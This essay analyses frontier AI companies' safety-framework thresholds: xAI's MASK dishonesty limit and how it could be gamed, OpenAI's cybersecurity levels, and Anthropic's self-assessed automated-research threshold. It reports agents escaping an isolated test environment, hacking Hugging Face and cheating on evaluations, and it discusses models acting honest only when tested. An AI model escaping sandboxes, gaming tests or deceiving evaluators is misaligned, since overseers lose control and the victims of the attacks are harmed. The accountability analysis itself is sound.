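Numerical thresholds seem to remove vagueness, and xAI tried them. In a February draft, xAI (2025) suggested that a model might have to score below 15 percent on a virology test on which expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent. In August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) dropped that limit and included two others. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 5 percent of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and have a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a test called MASK. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both limits in December.

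MASK tests a model on each question twice, once under pressure to lie and once neutrally, and counts contradictory answers as a lie. A hypothetical model that lies on 560 of 1,000 questions fails a limit on its rate of lying. The company still has three ways to make it pass without retraining it.

| What the company changes | How | Lies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 560 of 1,000 | 56% |
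| The prompt | Adds a standing instruction not to deceive | 470 of 1,000 | 47% |
| The test set | Drops 250 role-play questions, 200 of which drew lies | 360 of 750 | 48% |
| The configuration | Tests only the faster of the two modes it sells | 460 of 1,000 | 46% |

Only the first change might make the product any safer, and then only if every customer gets the same instruction.

xAI's published tests involve all three choices, although nothing indicates that xAI made them to get under a limit. It sensibly ran Grok 4.1 with the product's system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 49 percent when the model reasoned first and 46 percent when it did not. With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a result by about 3 points either way, so 49 percent is not a clear pass. For Grok 4.20, xAI used "a modified version" of MASK without describing the changes.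 It reported 27 percent for the single-agent mode and no result for the multi-agent mode, explaining that the test's prompts interfere with the instructions given to each agent.

The biology limit was also ambiguous because xAI's framework did not specify whether it applied to plain questions or to questions with a prompt injection, which is text designed to trick the filter. xAI's filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions without an injection and 20 percent with one. The first figure is within the 1-in-20 limit, but the second is four times the limit. xAI did not present either figure as a test of the limit, and the model itself might have refused some of the questions the filter missed.

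The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues, more basically, that MASK has little to do with the danger xAI was using it to control. A model with hidden goals could behave honestly whenever it suspected it was being tested. The post also points out that evasive answers do not count as lies. A model could therefore pass by learning to dodge more questions, without becoming any more honest. Grok 2 lied on 63 percent of questions, was honest on 14 percent and mostly dodged the rest.

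The number did at least let anyone see that xAI had exceeded its limit. About a week after publishing the August framework, xAI released a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) says this raised no serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The limit contained no exception for such models.

Nobody could make that comparison today, because the June version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) contains neither limit. It refers to "risk tiers" without setting them out, and says the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, still reports MASK results, but there is no longer a published maximum acceptable score. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025)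 says all safety frameworks establish "predefined thresholds", but xAI's tiers hardly serve that purpose if the public cannot read them.

### How much precision the science allows

The companies reply that nobody knows enough yet to set precise thresholds. Google DeepMind warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Meta calls evaluation "a nascent science" and keeps no fixed set of tests for that reason. The history of Cybench supports their argument. The best models have nearly maxed out the test, so a threshold based on it would soon be useless.

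A different criticism is that the frameworks already claim too much knowledge. Collman, Rogero and Brewer made this case in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in April 2025 as the writers' own views. A test shows what a model did for one group of testers, and later users may get more out of it. A low score is therefore a minimum for the model's ability, but companies tend to treat it as a maximum. The three inserted missing words into company sentences, so that Google DeepMind's safeguards applied to models that "{we assess to} pose risks of severe harm". They also wanted companies to publish the probability of catastrophe they were accepting.

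All five documents that Collman and colleagues reviewed have since been replaced, and some of the newer wording meets their objection. Google DeepMind's new level for models that might evade oversight applies when "we cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control, so the company has to show that the model is safe. But under the same framework, a model is also acceptable whenever the assessment finds that it has reached no level, because it "should not possess the capabilities" to do serious harm. This is the inference that Collman and colleagues criticised. xAI now says it estimates the probability and severity of each risk, but its framework contains no estimates. Collman and colleagues also claim that commercial pressure explains these omissions. They may be right, but we can't tell from the wording of a framework.

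Despite this uncertainty, Meta uses a numeric threshold to decide when to test further. If a model solves fewer than 75 percent of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten tries at each challenge, Meta rates its risk as "moderate or lower". Otherwise, Meta treats the model as high-risk until it has gone through harder tests. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model with a 13 percent chance of solving each challenge on any one try would, on average, solve about 75 percent of them within ten independent tries.

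Any published number also gives developers a target, and they can train on questions like those in the test until the score means little. Meta tries to prevent this by keeping some tests away from the teams that train its models. A precise number can still be too lenient. To illustrate its standards for biology, Meta says a model should refuse or answer safely at least 40 percent of the time under adversarial attack, so up to 60 percent of attacks could succeed.

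### A common floor

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a way to make thresholds comparable across companies. For misuse, they divide a risk into attack scenarios. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success, first without AI and then with it. They use test scores as evidence of how much a model raises these figures. Finally, they adjust for who can use the model.

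In a hypothetical case, if 1,000 attempts a year succeed 2 percent of the time and each success causes $1 million in harm, the expected annual harm is $20 million. If AI raises this to 1,500 attempts with a 4 percent success rate, the expected harm is $60 million, of which AI added $40 million. Restricting access to vetted customers might cut the added harm by 90 percent, to $4 million. Whether a model is acceptable could therefore depend on how it is released.

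Their calculation for cyberattacks starts from global damage of about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe most of the other inputs as their own assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number, which supports the companies' reply in that area. For automated AI research, they would measure the usual rate of AI progress and look for a model that breaks the trend.

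The cyber proposal, which does not depend on the dollar figures, sets its lowest threshold at completing a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The model must use fixed software and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The budget matters because models get further with more tokens. No model completed the attack before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, have since done so. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. The higher thresholds, for finding vulnerabilities and breaking into well-defended systems, are therefore now the most useful.

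Under this rule, a model crosses the threshold when the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. Anterola and colleagues intend this to stop a single lucky trial from deciding the result, but with the method they chose, the lower end is above zero after any success, so one is enough. The number of trials is a greater weakness. Testers must register it in advance, but the rule does not fix it, so a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would register a small number. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all of ten trials, but only about a 5 percent chance of failing all of sixty.

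## A disputed clause worked through: OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds in 2026

In 2026, critics twice accused OpenAI of misapplying its own cybersecurity thresholds. The February dispute was about which safeguards OpenAI needed for a model it treated as "High". In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, critics argued that a model had reached "Critical", the level above.

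### The thresholds and the responses

Both definitions come from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already in progress. In early September, OpenAI still applied the version 2 definition of Critical to a new model, Astra. Anyone repeating this exercise should first check for a newer version of the framework.

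| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | Security controls; safeguards against misuse "for external deployment"; safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |
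| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no person stepping in, or devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from only a high-level goal | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

A hardened system is one its owner has strengthened against attack. Misuse safeguards protect against malicious users, and misalignment safeguards protect against a model that acts on aims its developers did not intend. When the framework came out, AI Lab Watch called the High threshold "pretty vague" and said the Critical one sounded "extremely high".

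### February: did GPT-5.3-Codex need safeguards against misalignment?

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks.

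The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. California law now obliges OpenAI to follow its own framework. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had already defended itself in a note in the system card, writing that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without a human directing it.

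OpenAI did not claim to have the required safeguards, so the dispute was about whether the requirement applied. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". A Safeguards Report is the document in which OpenAI argues that its protections are good enough.

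**The case for OpenAI's reading.** The framework does contain the phrase "in conjunction with". Its table of thresholds has one column for the associated risk and another for the safeguards. The phrase is in the risk column, where it introduces a passage about models that could bypass monitoring or sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run code. Such a model could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so it is reasonable to look at the risk column to see what they are for. A model that cannot work alone for long does not pose the risk in that passage, so a safeguard against that risk would be pointless.

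The argument for the Midas Project's reading is that the safeguards column contains other conditions but does not mention autonomy. OpenAI limits the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so it could have added an autonomy condition there too.

A separate table covers abilities that OpenAI is still researching. In the entry for long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. This seems to settle the matter, unless the column heading, "Potential response", means the response applies only once a model has long-range autonomy. If OpenAI meant the entry literally, it should have been writing these reports since July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT Agent High for biological risk.

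The best evidence is in an appendix, where OpenAI lists five claims it could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is long-range autonomy evaluations. If the safeguard requirement covered only models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never use this claim, because every covered model would have that ability. The High cybersecurity entry is also the only one in the table of thresholds that refers to this part of the appendix.

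When nobody knows whether a model has long-range autonomy, the Midas Project's reading requires OpenAI to show either that the model lacks it or that other safeguards are enough. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement does not apply until someone shows that the model has it.

In February, nobody could show either. OpenAI wrote that it did "not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model works at a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these substitutes, and that internal experts agreed.

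The other results in the system card were mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular. Because there was no agreed threshold, each side could cite the results that supported its position.

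OpenAI also used two standards of proof in the same document. It treated the model as High because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of such autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both questions, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

The framework's purpose supports the same conclusion. OpenAI wanted to stop a model skilled at hacking from defeating the controls that OpenAI relies on for everything else. A safeguard that applies only after proof of autonomy serves that purpose poorly when no test can prove autonomy.

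The Midas Project's reading is therefore the better one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further, saying the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him. Calvin's claim seems slightly too strong, because the risk column gives OpenAI's reading some support.

The better reading does not prove that OpenAI broke its framework either. The misalignment safeguards apply only to "large-scale" internal deployment, a term OpenAI does not define. OpenAI did not use this as a defence, and it described its monitoring as covering all internal use of Codex through standard software. It might also have been able to argue that the model did not need stronger controls because the monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misalignment, but it did not present such an argument as a Safeguards Report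 for internal use.

### July: had a model reached Critical?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models ran as agents, programs that take actions on their own, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Many were trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions.

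Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. Sol agents also took part.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Four days later, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Calvin as saying "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said "a plain reading of it would say yes".

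OpenAI came closest to answering on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it had assessed previous models, including Sol, as High. It could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but Astra had not been involved in the break-in. OpenAI gave no level for the research model that had carried out most of the break-in. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical. So it had not designated the research model as Critical, and neither post explains why.

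The Critical definition has two alternative conditions, one about exploits and one about strategies. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The table compares each part of the definition with what OpenAI has published, including its 26 August technical report.

| Condition | Words of the definition | Public facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
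| Exploits | "functional zero-day exploits" | Agents found and used unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in another company's software | Yes |
| Exploits | "of all severity levels" | Some flaws gave agents extensive control, but the framework does not explain the phrase | Unclear |
| Exploits | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Agents compromised Hugging Face, OpenAI's research systems and an application hosted by a cloud company | Doubtful |
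| Exploits | "without human intervention" | OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed" | Yes |
| Strategies | "devise and execute end-to-end" | Agents went from an isolated test to copying private data in less than a week | Yes |
| Strategies | "novel strategies" | The framework gives the use of new zero-day exploits as an example of a novel operation | Yes |
| Strategies | "against hardened targets" | OpenAI concluded that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments" | Yes, in OpenAI's own words |
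| Strategies | "given only a high level desired goal" | OpenAI gave the agents test problems to solve, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face | Probably |

The public facts do not establish the exploit condition, mainly because three victims are hardly "many". The facts fit the strategy condition much better, and either condition is enough to meet the threshold.

OpenAI could still make two objections. The first is that the definition refers to "a model", whereas these agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, which OpenAI says took them well beyond what any one agent could have done. This objection is weak. OpenAI promises to test its models with the best available supporting software because an attacker would use it, and an attacker could also run many copies of one model. The objection may be stronger for Sol, because one Sol agent reproduced an attack that another agent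 had already worked out, which takes less skill than devising it.

The objection about hardened targets is more convincing. The agents used some Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and a system is less hardened if working credentials for it are public. But a month after the Fortune article, OpenAI itself described the environments as hardened, so the critics' case is stronger now than when they made it.

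The evidence OpenAI accepted for Astra came from controlled tests. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also cited benchmark results, including a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The research model attacked real companies, so OpenAI should explain why it treated the two models differently. It may have a good reason, since it has seen test results for the research model that outsiders have not. On the public facts, though, the research model probably met the Critical definition.

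### What a Critical rating would have required

The framework would then have required OpenAI to "halt further development", but it does not specify which development. If the halt covers only the Critical model, OpenAI did what was required without using the label, because by 25 July, the day of the Fortune article, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

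If the halt covers every model of similar ability, OpenAI carried out only part of it. It paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August but resumed smaller-scale work earlier under stricter controls.

Astra raises the same question. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. On 7 August, when it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it paused only the activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in the same post that declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later.

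OpenAI can defend this sequence from the text, because the halt lasts only until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and a company can specify a safeguard without having built it. Another part of the framework narrows this loophole by saying that a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development. For Astra, OpenAI described both what the safeguards must achieve and how it had tested them. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard that an outsider could use to judge that figure. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios reported that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical.

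The July incident also exposed a gap in the clause at issue in February. Even on the Midas Project's stricter reading, OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment". Only a small number of staff used the research model, and the break-in happened during an evaluation, which OpenAI could say is not a deployment at all. That reading might therefore not have covered the model that caused the most trouble. OpenAI has since closed much of this gap in practice by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools.

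### When a company clarifies a clause at release

In February, OpenAI released the first model to which an unclear clause applied, and explained the same day what it had meant by the clause. By then, the stricter reading could have meant delaying or restricting the model, so OpenAI had a reason to prefer the looser one.

This does not show bad faith. OpenAI pointed out the ambiguity itself, and it had made the clause relevant by rating the model High on uncertain evidence. But an outsider cannot tell an honest clarification from a convenient one if the company never published its intended meaning beforehand. Internal documents dated before the dispute would help, if OpenAI has any and will release them.

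OpenAI had time to fix the wording before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported on 10 December, eight weeks before the release, that the company was already planning as though each new model could reach High. Its models' score on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November.

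An adversarial reader should therefore look for ambiguous clauses before any model meets their conditions. For each clause, the reader can record in the commitment table both readings, the date, and whether either reading depends on a test that does not exist. The reader can then ask the company which reading it intends. The answer is more credible at that stage because the company is less likely to know which of its products will benefit.

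If the company does not answer, the stricter reasonable reading is a sensible default. Courts sometimes similarly interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. But companies may respond to this by promising less, so the reader should not stretch a clause beyond what its words and purpose support.

OpenAI's planned revision is a chance to ask such questions early. Besides the role of long-range autonomy, OpenAI has yet to settle how much internal use is "large-scale", whether an evaluation counts as deployment, how many systems are "many", and which models must stop when one is Critical.

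## Testing who decides that a threshold is crossed

OpenAI gave no level for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, and under its framework nobody else could assign one. Its Critical threshold is a self-assessed trigger, a condition that takes effect only when the company bound by it decides it has been met. Nearly all thresholds in frontier safety frameworks work this way, so a reader should check how the company applies a threshold as well as how it is worded. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best case to study, because in 2026 Anthropic defined it, redefined it, announced that it had not met it, and then announced that it had.

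### The choices inside a self-assessment

When a company reports that a model is below a threshold, it has already made several decisions that affect the answer.

The developer picks the tests. Until October 2024, Anthropic used evaluations it had specified in advance. Because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, it then switched to arguing from whatever evidence it had that a model was far enough from the threshold. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. That rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even after seeing non-public material, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to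 update the public report.

The company also decides how much effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Weak elicitation gives low scores. Anthropic's early policy set two numbers, 1 percent of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer. In 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort of a likely attacker, explaining that specific methods go out of date and that nobody yet knows how large the buffer should be. That is probably true, but an auditor could have checked whether the company met the 1 percent figure.

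The interval between tests matters because models keep improving after a test. In the same revision, Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three to six months of accumulated improvements, after finding that the shorter interval led its teams to prioritize frequency over quality.

The choice of which models to assess also matters. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but had not undergone all of Anthropic's pre-release tests. Leaving out such models can also hide a trend. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that including recent internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

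Finally, the company decides what to do when the evidence is unclear. It will treat the model as below the threshold if it has to establish that the model is dangerous, but as above the threshold if it has to rule the danger out. OpenAI used both standards in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, one for hacking ability and the other for autonomy. Banks that calculate their own capital requirements make similar choices.

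### Who signs

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives make the decision and the board comes in later.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the case | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Role of the board | Receives the decision promptly afterwards | Its safety committee may reverse the decision |

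OpenAI's board has a clearer power to overrule than Anthropic's board, which has a veto in one situation. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models already pose similar risks, its board must explicitly approve the Risk Report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. This officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to the policy. The same two people therefore decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and can ask the board to change that threshold.

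Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set a threshold at models that could "significantly help" capable teams make new biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic raised this in version 3.3 to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The revision loosened the threshold in this respect, which looks like an escape by redrafting, but tightened it in another. The old threshold applied only to weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and the new one includes weapons with comparable consequences. A model that significantly helps make a weapon comparable to COVID-19, but cannot substitute for scarce experts, could therefore fall below both versions.

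### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic worries about AI that automates AI research because every other danger could then arrive much sooner. It changed its definition of the threshold for this capability twice in less than five months.

| Version | Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | The threshold applies when Anthropic determines that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
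| 3.1 | 2 April | Anthropic changes how it applies the threshold, to reflect its "underlying intent" better |
| 3.4 | 8 July | The threshold applies when models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or when progress doubles for reasons that likely relate to automation |

In the changelog for version 3.1, Anthropic called its revisions "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that those to this threshold involved "some substantive changes".

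Anthropic's July definition gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This avoids the problem in Google DeepMind's top threshold, which a model can fail to meet because it costs three times as much as the people it replaces.

The second concerns the pace of progress, and has three parts:

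1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is higher of the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
2. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

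Doubling the rate of progress is a bigger step than it sounds, because growth compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the "effective" scale of a model grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, so the rate of progress has doubled when effective scale grows 81-fold in a single year, not 18-fold.

If AI improves only the algorithms and computing power still triples, the algorithms must improve 27-fold in a year (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes about four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's very uncertain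 guess is that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive. This calculation illustrates Anthropic's warning, in a footnote, that doubling researchers' productivity differs from doubling progress.

Anthropic has some control over the result because the baseline now depends on its judgement. In February the baseline was fixed at 2018 to 2024, but now Anthropic must judge which past periods were free of significant AI help. If growth had been 9-fold in earlier years but 15-fold in a later period that Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI, using the later period as the baseline would raise the bar from 81-fold to 225-fold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in August that it was fairly confident the 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders need to see the evidence because the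 same judgement can raise the bar.

In July Anthropic also said that the threshold is not crossed if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays steady. For example, if computing power stopped growing, progress might fall from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, and AI tools might bring it back up to 9-fold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, since a 9-fold gain is two 3-fold gains in a row, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It reasons that the slowdown from other causes might keep offsetting AI's help, so there would be no reason to expect an explosion in progress. Version 3.0's wording probably would not have covered this case either, since the models would be producing only one normal year of progress per year.

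This answer fits a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but it fits less well with the safeguards Anthropic recommends to the industry at this threshold. In those recommendations, Anthropic warns that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. That danger depends on how much of the research AI does, and in the imagined case AI does a great deal. The replacement test would cover the extreme version, and Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI would cover some of the rest.

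### Three months from "not met" to "met"

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, concluded that the company's models had not reached the threshold. The models were writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems, but the company did not think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to Zinner.

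METR had access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version imply a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to 2. With the policy's example figures, a factor of 1.97 means roughly 76-fold progress in a year, compared with the threshold of 81-fold.

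No available measurement is precise enough to resolve a gap that small. METR made a broader estimate the same day in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With a baseline of 9-fold progress a year, that range runs from 17-fold to 729-fold.

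Anthropic's August conclusion was defensible, because most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. But the conclusion depended on the standard of proof. Anthropic treats the threshold as met only "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds, while Google DeepMind's threshold for models that might evade oversight uses the words "we cannot rule out". If Anthropic had used those words here, METR's finding that a crossing was plausible would have been enough for the July models to meet the threshold.

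Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, changed its position in the documents it filed for investors. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it, without having seen the unredacted assessment. On 9 November Anthropic wrote in the system card for its new model, Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

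Zinner points out that the system card and the filing do not contradict each other, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where Anthropic's research is heading. The word "expect" in the definition makes this possible. Including it is sensible, because a company that waited for benchmark scores to show an acceleration would act too late, after the research behind it had taken place.

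But Anthropic set no limit on how far ahead it may look. A company that expects progress to double three years from now could declare the threshold met today or wait until then, and either would be consistent with the text. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Its forecasts for future models are among the material that METR saw but could not publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, in August, Anthropic already expected the doubling. If it did, it had met its own definition while reporting that it had not.

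### When external review becomes compulsory

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, because the company removed its commitment to pause in the February rewrite. Its plans for this threshold, such as near-complete logging of its AI development and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour, are largely roadmap goals. Anthropic makes one firmer promise that depends on the threshold, which is to complete a full external review "anytime a Risk Report covers *highly capable* models and is *significantly redacted*".

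Anthropic's policy counts a model as highly capable only if the company has concluded that the model is over the automated research threshold. The duty to review therefore depends on Anthropic's conclusion rather than on the model's ability. If METR's suspicion about the July models is correct, Anthropic had models over the threshold in August, but its policy did not require a review.

The November determination makes the clause harder to apply. Read literally, the clause requires a *model* to cross the threshold. On that reading the determination changes nothing, because Anthropic based it on future models and stated that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The next Risk Report is due by 14 February 2027. If it covers only models that Anthropic rates the same as Mythos 5.2, the company could redact the report heavily and truthfully say that it covered no highly capable model.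 The determination would also not affect Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model, because it identified no such model.

There is a reasonable argument the other way. The second route to the threshold concerns the pace of progress, which is not a property of any single model. If Anthropic can meet the threshold without any model crossing it, part of the definition of "highly capable" applies to very little. Anthropic also writes that the threshold "is intended to reflect our definition of *highly capable* models", which suggests that it meant the two to match. It included expectations so that it could act early, which achieves little if an expectation triggers no duty.

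A defender of the literal reading could answer that the expected models will count as highly capable when they arrive. That answer is coherent and leaves no word in the clause redundant, so the November determination probably does not satisfy the clause as written, although it satisfies the clause's apparent purpose. Anthropic's table of plans lists externally reviewed Risk Reports among its measures at this threshold, with no condition about redactions, but the table adds no promises.

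The other condition, that the report is significantly redacted, is easier to meet. It applies if the omissions would stop an outside reader from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with the report's conclusions. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can make that judgement. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative about acceleration, with Anthropic saying that the evidence could help other AI developers speed up. A Risk Report with similar omissions would surely count as significantly redacted.

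Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an external review even when neither condition holds. This closes much of the gap if the Trust uses the power. According to The Next Web, it had not done so when Anthropic published the August report. A review the Trust requests can also be private.

Anthropic has voluntarily commissioned reviews, but on weaker terms than those of a compulsory review, in which outside experts would between them see every section with only legally necessary redactions, and could publish any criticism that did not reveal confidential information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or make any redactions, and the reviewers did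 not change their conclusions. The veto still matters to a reader of the text, because Anthropic could use it against a harsher review.

### What Anthropic missed about its own safeguards

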